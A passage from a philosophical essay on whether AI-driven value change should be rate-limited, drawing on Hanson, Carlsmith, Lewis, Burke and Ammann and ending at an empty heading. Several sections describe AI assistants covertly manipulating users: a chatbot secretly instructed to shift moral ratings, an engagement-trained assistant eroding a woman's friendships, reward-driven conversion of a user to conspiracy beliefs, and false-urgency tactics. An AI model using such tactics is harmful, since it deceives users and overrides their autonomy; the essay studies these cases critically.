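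General principles don't remove the difficulty, because a utilitarian still has to predict an act's consequences, and a follower of Kant still has to work out what would happen if everyone did the same. Vallor instead recommends cultivating moral skill, which includes noticing what matters in an unfamiliar situation and responding well to it. Danaher compares this with teaching law students to think critically, since courts and parliaments will change many of the rules the students memorise.

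Vallor's advice, like Swierstra's call for resilience, is about coping with rapid change rather than slowing it. But it gives some support for limiting the pace, because people improve a skill through feedback. Danaher asks how a moral expert could know that her judgement was getting better, and suspects that she would need some abstract standards to measure it against. She would also need to see how her decisions turned out. If circumstances have changed completely by then, what she learns may be of little use for her next decision.

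The reviewer of Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks she sometimes exaggerates how new the problem is, because the move from farms to factories transformed families and communities long before the information age. The reviewer also notes that people learn virtue from examples they trust, and that these have become harder to find as communities have broken up. If so, people may be getting worse at testing values at a time when they have more values to test.

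### The long reflection

Some philosophers want humanity to spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before it does anything irrevocable, a period they call the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, said this period might last tens of thousands of years and would come before a decision such as whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). The idea's best-known supporters are Toby Ord, who proposed "centuries (or more)", and William MacAskill, who proposed perhaps a million years (both quoted in Hanson, 2021, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*).

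A long reflection would delay irreversible actions but leave people's values free to change, and its supporters hope they will change a great deal. A society that has moved far past the right balance can still turn back if it has done nothing irreversible. The argument from testing therefore supports keeping mistakes reversible at least as strongly as it supports limiting the pace of change.

Hanson thinks this is far harder than it sounds. In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that countless small choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing this for centuries would require what amounts to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and if any small group could veto ending it, it might continue forever. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting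 physical progress could undermine people's rationality, and with it their capacity for moral progress.

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, argues that people lack much more than time. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise it, they treat morality as a contest for status, and they fall easily for flattery and plausible arguments. Dai thinks fixing these flaws will take a long process that may fail, but has a little hope because humanity has somehow made progress on them over a very long period.

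Ord replied that the two ideas were parts of the same thing, and that Hanson had attacked a straw man. The delay would cover only radical steps, such as settling the galaxy or building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while other technology could continue to develop. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years. His reply answers the charge of stagnation well, but it answers the charge of world government less well, because someone would still have to stop every country and company from building superintelligence for all that time. MacAskill has since widened the goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents the long reflection as only one possible form of "viatopia", a stage from which society could reach something close to the best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

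### Whether AI can speed up the testing

AI could help people find mistakes in their values sooner, as well as making those values change faster. If it helped people find their mistakes ten times as fast, their values could change ten times as fast without going further wrong before they noticed, and this argument would give no reason to slow down.

There is a little evidence that AI helps people reason about morality. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), an experiment with discussion groups, scored participants on how well they supported their claims with reasons or qualifications. Groups with a supportive AI teammate averaged 0.86 and groups without AI averaged 0.76, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A contrarian AI made practically no difference (0.77), although one might expect an opponent to be best at exposing mistakes. Higher scores also don't rule out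 later regret, because people can give excellent reasons for values they come to regret.

Other researchers have designed AI systems specifically for reflection. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that lets a user argue with an AI about a moral question. A separate model then shows the user where the two sides agreed, differed and might find common ground, and another assesses how far the user acknowledged uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. This might well help someone notice a weak argument sooner. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) sets out a test for AI moral assistants, in which a researcher presents a dilemma, hesitates or resists, and finally asks what the AI would choose in the user's place. Researchers can use this test to compare assistants' replies, but not to find out whether those replies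 would improve anyone's judgment.

The same kind of conversation can also steer people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" while subtly pushing users' ratings of an immoral act. It was told to raise ratings below the midpoint and lower those above it, without revealing the direction. The push depended on where a user started, not on which rating was right, yet the changes lasted. Rahman and colleagues measured brief shifts even without such instructions. An assistant that speeds up reflection may therefore also introduce mistakes that people then have to find.

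*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that once AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, they should make most high-stakes decisions and sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments. AIs would then do most of the reflecting, and could presumably get through centuries of human debate very quickly. But people would have to either adopt conclusions they had not tested or live under decisions based on values they did not share.

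Some of the delay comes from waiting for consequences, which faster thinking would not shorten. Suppose the woman spends one of her three years thinking and the other two waiting. An assistant that made her thinking ten times as fast would shorten the delay only to 2.1 years. She could then change by about 2.9 points a year instead of 2 and keep the overshoot at 6 points.

AI might also sometimes shorten the wait. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines a high-school student who wants to be a doctor because it would make her parents proud, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. She might have learned this from a few weeks of helping on a hospital ward at seventeen, and an assistant could have suggested it. It is much harder to think of a trial that would show the woman working late at the office what two years of those evenings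 will do to her marriage.

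## The view that rapid change damages relations between generations

Some people object to rapid change because they think that people of different ages need enough in common to teach, trust and look after one another, and that very fast change would leave them without it. When the woman who took forty years to put her career first lost her parents, she still valued family and home town nearly as much as they did. If she had changed in four months, they would have lived to see that she no longer shared the values they thought they had taught her.

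### How the death of the old slows change

Adults do revise their values, but many keep most of what they cared about when young. Much of the change in a society's values therefore comes from cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different values take their place. Because this replacement is slow, it has always put a crude limit on how fast values change.

Suppose adults live from 20 to 80, in equal numbers at every age, and never change their values after 20. Each year, one in sixty adults dies and a 20-year-old takes their place. Even if every new adult from today onwards adopts some new value, it will take 30 years for half of all adults to hold it and 60 years for all of them to. An AI assistant that talks to people of every age could speed this up by changing the values of existing adults. If it persuaded a tenth of the remaining holdouts each year, half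 of all adults would hold the new value in under seven years, even without counting deaths.

Relying on generational turnover to slow change also has drawbacks. Deffner and colleagues (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, modelled a population in which only the young learn. When the environment changes, what the adults learned stops working and they never learn anything else, so the population recovers only as new learners grow up. Anyone who thinks a society's present values are bad might welcome a technology that could change older people's values too.

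Faster change in values would not necessarily push the generations apart. Suppose each year's 20-year-olds differ from the previous year's by half a point on some scale, and everyone keeps the values they had at 20. An 80-year-old then differs from a 20-year-old by 30 points. If an AI assistant also moves everyone's values by 5 points a year in the same direction, society changes much faster, but the gap stays at 30. Generations grow apart when their values change at different speeds. Someone who cares only about the gap between grandparents and grandchildren could therefore either slow change among the young or speed it up among the old, and has most reason to worry about AI that influences the young more than the old.

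### When experience stops being useful

Even if the generations keep pace with each other, fast change can make older people's knowledge less useful. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa compares the speed of social change with the speed at which one generation replaces another. In *Terrorists and High-Speed Surfers* (2011), he describes three stages, using work and family as indicators. The rough dates in the table come from Bart Zantvoort's summary of Rosa's theory for a blog on the history of ideas.

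| Speed of change | Work | Family | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than the turnover of generations | Sons inherit their fathers' occupations | The same structure lasts for centuries | Until about 1800 |
| At the pace of generations | Each person chooses one occupation for life | Each couple founds a family that lasts until they die | About 1800 to 1970 |
| Faster than the turnover of generations | People change jobs repeatedly | Divorce and remarriage become common | Since about 1970 |

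Rosa defines the present as the period over which past experience is still a reliable guide to what will happen, and argues that this period has been shrinking. The three or four generations alive at any time can remember about 80 to 100 years between them. When important changes took longer than that, grandparents could tell children what their lives would be like. Once such changes regularly happened within living memory, grandparents began to expect their grandchildren's lives to differ from their own, and people came to believe in progress. At the fastest stage, which Rosa thinks became dominant only after 1989, even a person's own experience from twenty years ago may mislead them.

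*on social acceleration* (2019) quotes Rosa's worry about the "load-bearing capacity" of a society in which generations live increasingly different lives and people's experience loses its value. It adds that many people now think it normal to see the person they were five years ago as a stranger.

Rosa admits that his scheme is simplified and that sociologists have no agreed way to measure the rate of social change. Jobs and marriages are also weak evidence about values. Rosa cites an estimate that a university-educated American worker changes jobs eleven times in forty years, but such a worker could keep her father's religion throughout.

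The American anthropologist Margaret Mead distinguished three kinds of culture by whom people learn from, according to *Immigrants in time* (1970), The Spectator's review of her book *Culture and Commitment*. In traditional cultures, children learn mainly from their elders, and a boy can see his own future in his grandfather's life. After a migration, a catastrophe or a radical change in technology, people learn largely from their peers. Mead thought the world was entering a period in which adults would also have to learn from their children, because everyone who had grown up before the Second World War was an immigrant in time. *Bridging the Digital Divide for Rural Older Adults by Family Intergenerational Learning* applies her idea to rural China, where younger relatives can teach older ones digital skills.

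According to *A Study of the Generation Gap*, a newspaper review from 1971, Mead observed that even parents who expect their children to behave differently feel threatened by a sudden change in the kind of values their children hold. Yet she was optimistic and did not ask for slower change. She wanted adults to teach children how to learn rather than what to learn, and to teach them the value of commitment without telling them what to commit to.

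Deffner and McElreath built a model to answer Mead's question, and their results give her some support. If good habits help people survive, reaching old age is a sign of having them, but when conditions change often, an old person's habits may be out of date. In the model, older people were better adapted when the environment was stable and good behaviour was hard to learn but important for survival. Even then, a preference for copying the old evolved only when learners sometimes copied wrongly. Fast change may therefore give the young a good reason to stop asking their grandparents for practical advice, though most people also have other reasons to visit them.

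Mead did not consider that people might also learn from AI systems. A boy who asks an assistant how to cook, apologise to a friend or choose a career does not need to ask his grandfather or his classmates, and his grandfather can ask the same assistant how to use his phone. The two could lose the habit of learning from each other even if their values hardly changed, and a limit on the pace of value change would not prevent this.

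### What the old might claim

Old people may think the young owe them something even when the old have nothing useful to teach. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines someone who will live a long life but knows that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after her death. Many of her projects would probably seem pointless to her, even some she never expected to see finished, such as cancer research. Scheffler concludes that much of what people care about depends on their confidence that others will live on after them.

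A woman compiling a dictionary of a dying language might also want some of the people who outlive her to care about the language. If the dictionary will take another thirty years, she has reason to care whether interest in it disappears in five years or in a hundred. But if her project is to keep people speaking the language indefinitely, slower change only postpones its failure.

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a kind of conservatism in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He thought people had reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. He did not extend this to injustice, which has no value worth keeping. A change of values can threaten such things, as when a congregation loses its faith and lets a beautiful church fall down. A slower loss of faith would only delay the collapse, so Cohen's objection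 is mainly to the outcome rather than the pace.

Edmund Burke, the Anglo-Irish politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, comes closest to objecting to the pace of change. He described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He warned that if people changed the state as often as their fashions, no generation would be linked to the next, and people would be little better than "the flies of a summer". Burke accepted reform, but wanted it slow enough for people to see the effect of each step.

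Burke was writing about constitutions, but his idea of a partnership between generations can be extended to values, where it resembles Parfit's chain of overlapping connections. If each generation keeps 80 per cent of its parents' values, only about a third of the original values remain after five generations, but parents and children still share most of their values. If each keeps only 30 per cent, most values are lost between every parent and child. This is a reason to limit how much values change from parent to child, while letting them change almost completely over centuries.

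### What the young might claim

Thomas Jefferson thought the dead had no authority over the living. In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next. He calculated from a French mortality table that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after about 19 years, because by then most of the people who could have agreed to it would be dead. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal.

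Jefferson used cohort replacement to decide how long a law could last. In the simple population described above, his rule would let a law last 30 years instead of 19. The rule sets no maximum speed for change, so the living may rewrite everything immediately. It would also apply to a legal limit on the pace of value change, which would lapse unless a new set of adults renewed it.

However, the argument that past generations should not decide how people live today applies only to people who have died. A grandmother who dislikes what AI is doing to her family is still alive, and she has as good a claim as her grandson to a say in how they live.

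*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's partial defence of the dead. He argued that the living may owe nothing for the earth in its natural state, but they owe something to the earlier people whose improvements they benefit from. Madison thought they could meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. On his view, people who use a library might have to keep it open to the public because its founder asked them to, however quickly their other values change.

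Children have a different claim, which the American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). He argued that adults hold some of a child's rights, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, in trust until she is old enough to use them. Parents can violate these rights years in advance by closing off the choices. One of his cases concerned Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school after eighth grade. A community that used AI to keep its children's values from changing would face the same objection.

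Speed hardly matters to Feinberg's argument. An AI tutor would wrong a girl by narrowing her interests to one career over ten years, but not by getting her excited about six careers in a month. A rate limit also suits children poorly because they have few settled values against which to measure change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a young child as part agent and part clay. Her parents cannot simply ask who she wants to become, because there may not yet be an answer.

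### Ruling one's successors

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation has power over its successors because it shapes their surroundings and upbringing, and it limits the power of its predecessors by rebelling against tradition. Lewis imagined that one generation would eventually learn, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Later people might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how those machines would be used. Even within the ruling generation, only a few hundred people, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make these decisions.

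Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but C. S. Lewis thought they used to pass on a morality that they were also bound by. He compared them to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. The people he called the Conditioners would choose which morality to produce, and he thought they would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He also didn't think the young could simply discard what they had inherited. He argued that anyone who recognises a duty to posterity must recognise an equally binding duty to parents.

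A limit on pace would partly answer C. S. Lewis's fear that a group he called the Conditioners could fix the values of later generations. Suppose no AI system may move people's values by more than 1 point a year on some scale. Whoever controlled the systems for 30 years could move those values by at most 30 points, and their successors could spend the next 30 years moving them back. Without a limit, the Conditioners might change all of people's values within a year, including any wish to change them back.

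But the limit would also bind later generations. Successors who wanted to use AI to move 60 points in their 30 years could get only halfway, because their grandparents had chosen the speed. If rebellion is how a generation limits its predecessors' power, a generation that slows all its successors' rebellions increases its own power over them. The limit would be much milder if it covered only what AI systems do to people, since the young could still argue one another out of their grandparents' values at any speed. It would also help if the limit applied to the people who made it and expired after Jefferson's 19 years.

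Carlsmith thinks C. S. Lewis counts too many things as tyranny. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty. That person has not enslaved Bob, because Bob had no earlier values to override and is as free as anyone to act on the ones he has. If Alice already existed, breaking into her house and altering her brain would be quite different, because she would already have values and would not want anyone to change them.

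This distinction matters for cohort replacement, which changes a society mostly by adding new people while older people keep their values. An AI that changes the values of sixty-year-olds without their agreement is more like the intruder in Alice's house. That seems a better reason than speed to worry about AI bypassing the brake, and it would apply even if the AI took forty years. But Carlsmith does not think the distinction settles everything, because adults are still partly clay and reshape one another whenever they argue, make friends or fall in love.

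### Meeting one's descendants

Hanson thinks that people who fear AI mostly have a much older fear of sharing the world with descendants unlike themselves. In 2012 he commented on "Intelligence Explosion", a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. He quoted one of its warnings with "descendants" in place of "machines" and argued that the substitution made little difference.

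He argues that, historically, humanity's power has grown at an increasing rate, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster. Meanwhile, people live as long as before or longer, so each lifetime contains more change. Old people increasingly live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. In the earlier example, either doubling the pace of change or extending lives to 140 years would raise the gap between the oldest and youngest adults from 30 points to 60.

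Hanson uses the term "value totalitarians" for people who would hold back progress until they could control what their successors will value. He doubts they could succeed and fears the concentration of power they would need, though he grants the option deserves consideration. A rate limit is less ambitious because it lets later people choose their own direction, but someone would still have to enforce it.

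Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases two debates in which Hanson defended this argument. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked whether delay might give people more control over future values. Hanson thought delay was unlikely to matter in the long run. That may be right about people a thousand years from now, but his argument is about people who are alive together. For them, a delay of fifty years could matter a great deal, because many of the old would die before meeting the descendants they would have disliked.

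In the other debate, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said that people were already adapting almost as fast as they could. Hanson thought they could adapt even if the economy doubled every year. He said that much of today's change happens out of sight. A century ago, he said, the same rate of change disrupted people's lives more because they were moving from farms to cities. If he is right, how much a change disturbs relations between generations depends partly on how much of it people notice.

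One reply to Hanson's comment on "Intelligence Explosion" is that calling something a descendant does not make it one. Calling a nuclear weapon humanity's child, for example, would give us no reason to treat it like a child. Another reply is that earlier generations rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents. These are good replies if the fear is that AI will kill everyone, but they do less to answer Hanson if the descendants are human and AI has only changed their values.

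Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to steer it more if Hanson is right that human values would drift even without AI, until later people built a world that the present generation would find worthless even after careful reflection. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix their values for them, but this does not answer the argument. Almost everyone is glad that nobody gave them different values, and beings who loved suffering would be glad of it too.

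Carlsmith would ask instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would have been glad. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by Aristotle's own standards. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz expected most ancient people to approve of much of the modern world once they got over the shock, while Hanson thought many would still object to how people now treat their gods, elders and family lines. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later people value.

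Carlsmith's test is about the direction of change, since drifting more slowly towards a worthless world would only delay reaching it. Pace matters mainly because explaining a new value to someone who does not share it takes time. Aristotle is long dead, but the woman's parents are still alive, and she could spend a few evenings telling them why the job has come to matter so much to her. If her values change again before they understand, she will have to start over.

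## The view that the method of influence matters, not its speed

The woman's parents might care more about how the assistant changed her than how quickly. If it asked good questions and gave true answers, they could regret the result without thinking that anyone had wronged her. But they would object to a change that took forty years if the assistant had exaggerated their faults and flattered her about her talent. On this view, a change of values is wrong when it comes about through deception, influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, or a loss of control over who she becomes, and speed is at most a sign that one of these has happened.

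### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The AI researcher Nora Ammann defends a version of this view in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect how values change. On this account, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produces it, much as an election can be legitimate whoever wins.

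Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert with a jazz-loving friend, but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he loves the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting, and within a few weeks is obsessed.

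Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is harder to classify. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but Finley had no earlier inkling that jazz was worth loving, and the company behind the videos cared mainly about profit. Daniel and Finley changed at about the same speed, so speed can't explain why Finley's case is more troubling. Ammann explains the difference by self-determination, meaning how far the person drives the change and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose.

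On this account, it is also wrong for AI systems to obstruct legitimate change. An assistant that suggested hobbies based only on someone's existing tastes might keep him from ever finding a new one. A rate limit that slowed Daniel down would obstruct a change he had chosen.

Readers answered Ammann with hard cases. Antidepressants can change what a person cares about, and few people object when someone takes them voluntarily. But suppose a patient has a rare reaction that nobody foresaw and develops a severe mental illness. Her choice to take the drug then seems a much weaker reason to accept the change. In another case, someone offers a peaceful man a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him one percentage point more like a mass murderer. Each pill also makes him more willing to take the next, so he may become someone he would have dreaded becoming, even though he chose every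 step.

A third case challenges the requirement that people be able to turn back. Someone crossing a rope bridge may reasonably commit to reaching the other side if stopping halfway is dangerous, and some changes of values might be similar. Ammann sees the argument's appeal but doubts that anyone can know which irreversible changes a wiser version of the person would accept. Ammann would not even press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could back out, but admits that self-determination is not all that matters.

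Pace plays a small role in this account because it affects whether people can stop a change, and one that is over in ten minutes leaves them little time to do so. But honest arguments can work just as quickly, and nobody can simply decide to find a good argument unconvincing. Self-determination therefore should not require that people can halt every change midway. More plausibly, it requires that they can keep examining what changed them, and change back if it does not hold up.

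### What makes influence manipulative

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Philosophers have struggled to define this difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their attempts into three groups.

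Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because the target does not notice it. But a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides nothing, and graphic pictures of diseased lungs appeal to emotion without obviously manipulating smokers. Others define it as trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello but leaves out nagging. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers the teenager but leaves out Iago. Robert Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by saying that manipulators induce mistakes, which can be faulty beliefs, faulty feelings, or choices against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will work, because there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence.

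None of these definitions refers to speed, and some tactics need a lot of time. Nagging works because it goes on and on.

AI adds a difficulty about intent. A company might design a system to try out different messages and keep those that hold people's attention. The system could settle on tactics we would call manipulative in a person, although nobody at the company intended them. Michael Klenk's account handles this case well. He thinks a manipulator is someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A designer who rewards a system for keeping users talking, and never asks why they stay, is negligent in this way.

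### Preferences about how to change

People also have views about how their own values should change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of higher-order preference. A meta-preference concerns which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes she did not have them. A preference-change preference concerns how a person comes to have her preferences. She might want to lose her prejudices by getting to know people, but not by hypnosis. Drawing on the philosopher Ben Colburn, the paper explains that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because a person who is unaware of what caused a preference cannot correctly understand why she has it. On this account, learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

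On many theories, a person's real interests are what she would want with full information, no pressure and enough time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Kanwal and Tran also treat a limit on the size and speed of AI influence as a meta-preference. If that is right, pace matters to people who want to change slowly, and an assistant could offer them a limit as a setting without imposing it on everyone else.

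Slowing people down can itself be a way to manipulate them. Behavioural scientists use the word "sludge" for obstacles that discourage people from doing what is good for them, such as a cancellation form that takes an hour. A compulsory delay on changing one's values could work the same way, since people may give up on a change they want if it takes too long.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, ask what an assistant should do when its user's preferences change. A common proposal is to serve her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and thought harder. This works when her preferences change because she has learned something. If she stops wanting a job when she hears that it involves constant travel, she has corrected a mistake, and the assistant should help her find another job.

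But suppose she knows all the relevant facts and simply comes to care more about her career than her family. Her new values are no better informed than her old ones, so the assistant cannot use the proposal to decide which to serve. If it always serves her current preferences, it may do best by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy. If it balances her past, present and future preferences, someone has to choose the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the assistant needs standards for acceptable changes, and they want society to negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good assistant would let a user's values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. This ideal allows changes that nobody chose and does not require change to be slow, though it leaves open what counts as manipulation.

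### An afternoon's argument and eight years of flattery

A father has always taken his son's ambitions more seriously than his daughter's. One afternoon he asks an AI assistant how to divide his savings between them, and it asks him what difference between the children justifies giving the boy more. He tries for hours to think of one and can't. By evening he takes his daughter's ambitions as seriously as his son's. On a 100-point scale, the weight he gives hers has risen by 40 points.

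A woman talks to an AI assistant every evening for eight years. Its maker earns more the longer people talk, and training has made its replies slightly warmer whenever she complains about her friends. The weight she gives to friendship falls by 5 points a year, too little for her to notice, and by 40 points over the eight years. If someone had shown her the pattern in the first year, she would have switched the assistant off.

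A rate limit of 10 points a year would allow everything the second assistant did. It would also make the first assistant spread the father's change over four years, by which time his daughter might have given up on university. An influence budget would not distinguish the cases either, since both people moved by 40 points. To obey the rate limit, the first assistant would have to hold back a question that the father would have wanted to hear. Controlling someone's beliefs by withholding good reasons is close to manipulation, which is wrong on this view.

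A supporter of the limit might say that the father's values never changed. He had always cared about fairness, and that afternoon he learned what it required. This is a reasonable description, but exempting such changes from the limit would require someone to judge the method of influence, by deciding whether an argument had shown a person what their values required or had replaced those values.

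The father's case also assumes that the argument was sound. Dai's worry about arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive applies here, because they feel much like good arguments to the person they persuade.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, uses rules that fit the view that method matters. A conversation does not count as distorting a user's values if she reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her. These rules would rightly clear the father's assistant. They might also clear the woman's, because by the eighth year she would say that her coolness towards her friends was entirely her own.

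### Pace as evidence of manipulation

If observers can't tell manipulation from honest argument, a rule against manipulation may be impossible to enforce, and a limit on pace may be the best substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the question of how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so it also covers persuasion that some people consider neutral or beneficial.

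*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 because he does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. Once he has become one, he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the ratings add up to 100, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him. The same holds for any longer period.

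Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics describing this apparent manipulation can also describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, a boy might hate his first piano lesson and love all the later ones. They also compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when people's preferences change. Every one either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, in many settings recommending that the AI do nothing.

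Warning users doesn't remove the need for outside checks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had told them about the bias. A regulator who cannot judge the method of influence could at least compare users' values in January and May. This is also hard to measure, but it doesn't require deciding which arguments were honest.

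California law already uses pace as evidence in this way. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and leads to an unfair result. Among other things, a court considers any "haste or secrecy" in changing someone's property rights, and whether the change was appropriate given how long the two people had known each other. It must also consider how vulnerable the victim was and how much authority the other person seemed to have. So if an old man signs his house over to a nurse he met three weeks ago, the haste counts against her, but it is only part of the case.

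A hypothetical example shows why it makes more sense to investigate fast changes than to cap them. Suppose 1,000 users undergo large changes in their values, 100 of them because of manipulation, and that 60 of those 100 change quickly, as do 90 of the other 900.

| | Manipulated | Not manipulated | Share manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed quickly | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Changed slowly | 40 | 810 | about 5% |

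A regulator with time to investigate 150 people should start with those whose values changed quickly. But a cap would slow down 90 people whom nobody had manipulated, and would miss 40 of the victims. Companies that knew about the cap could also manipulate people slowly enough to stay under it, and it would then restrict only people whom nobody had manipulated. The cap would still do some good, because slower manipulation would give a victim's friends more time to intervene, though smaller steps are harder to notice.

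The method of influence may also be easier to observe in AI systems than in people. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how AI models manipulate users over several turns of conversation, gives rules for identifying 15 tactics. Some of these rules compare a model's reasoning with what it tells the user. For example, a reply that states specific false facts counts as fabrication if the reasoning contains no solid evidence or source for them. Nobody can read a human salesman's thoughts to make the same comparison. These rules would probably miss the assistant that cooled the woman's friendships, because it may never have reasoned about her friends. But an auditor who compared thousands of its replies could find that it was warmer when users complained about their friends. This would expose slow manipulation as well as fast, which a limit on pace cannot do.

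For someone who cares only about method, the speed of a change matters only as evidence of how it came about. If a complete and accurate record showed only honest reasons that the person was free to examine, no objection would remain, however fast the change was. Similarly, the bank stops worrying about a burst of spending once the customer confirms that the purchases were hers.

Haste can, however, be part of the method. One of the tactics in *CogManip* is false urgency, where the AI insists that the user "must act immediately" and so deprives her of time to reflect and check. Here speed is more than a clue, because the manipulation works by rushing her. But the fault is in preventing her from thinking, which has little to do with how far her values move in a year. An assistant could rush someone past all her objections one evening and then leave her alone for eleven months, which would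 keep its average pace low. The father changed much faster than that average, but he had the whole afternoon to think and could have taken another week. Assistants should therefore let people take as long as they want. A limit on pace would make them take longer even when they have finished thinking.

### Consent to rapid change

A patient might ask a therapist to help her stop needing her father's approval. If the therapy worked in one session instead of fifty, she would probably be delighted. Her consent removes any objection to the speed itself, but only if the therapist obtained it honestly, so one still has to look at the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most medical ethicists think manipulation makes consent invalid, so a therapist who frightened her into agreeing could not appeal to her consent.

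Students cannot know in advance which values their education will leave them with, and small children do not consent at all. Yet few people think a school wrongs its pupils whenever a lesson changes what they care about. Honest teaching seems to be acceptable without pupils' consent to the specific changes in their values, however fast they learn.

Religious conversion shows how the method of influence can undermine consent. Suppose someone signs up for a weekend retreat and comes home with a new faith. Her agreement to go counts for a lot if she spent the weekend praying, arguing and walking in the woods, but for little if the organisers kept her awake and cut her off from her family. California's definition of undue influence lists control over sleep and over contact with other people among the suspicious tactics, and spiritual advisers among those whose apparent authority a court should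 consider.

One remedy is to ask for consent repeatedly. A slow change allows more chances to ask than a very fast one, but each answer comes from someone the process has already altered. The man with the pills could consent a hundred times, and by the end his consent would not be reassuring. It would probably help more to ask him before the first pill whether he would accept the final result.

People may even consent to manipulation. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. His manipulation supports her own decision, although an honest method would have been better. If she had asked him beforehand to use any trick that worked, she would seem to have no complaint. Someone giving up smoking could make the same request of an AI assistant.

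People can still consent to changes they later regret. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A woman who asked an assistant to help her put her career first within four months may have no complaint against the assistant, but her parents did not consent to the change.

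## The view that slowing value change does harm

Slow change also affects people who never consented to the delay. The father in that example came to take his daughter's ambitions seriously in one afternoon. Under the rate limit, he would have needed four years, and she would have spent those years coming second to her brother. When a whole society holds a value that wrongs people, everyone it wrongs has to wait. Some people oppose a limit on pace because it would protect those whose values are changing at the expense of those who suffer from the old values.

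### The cost of delay

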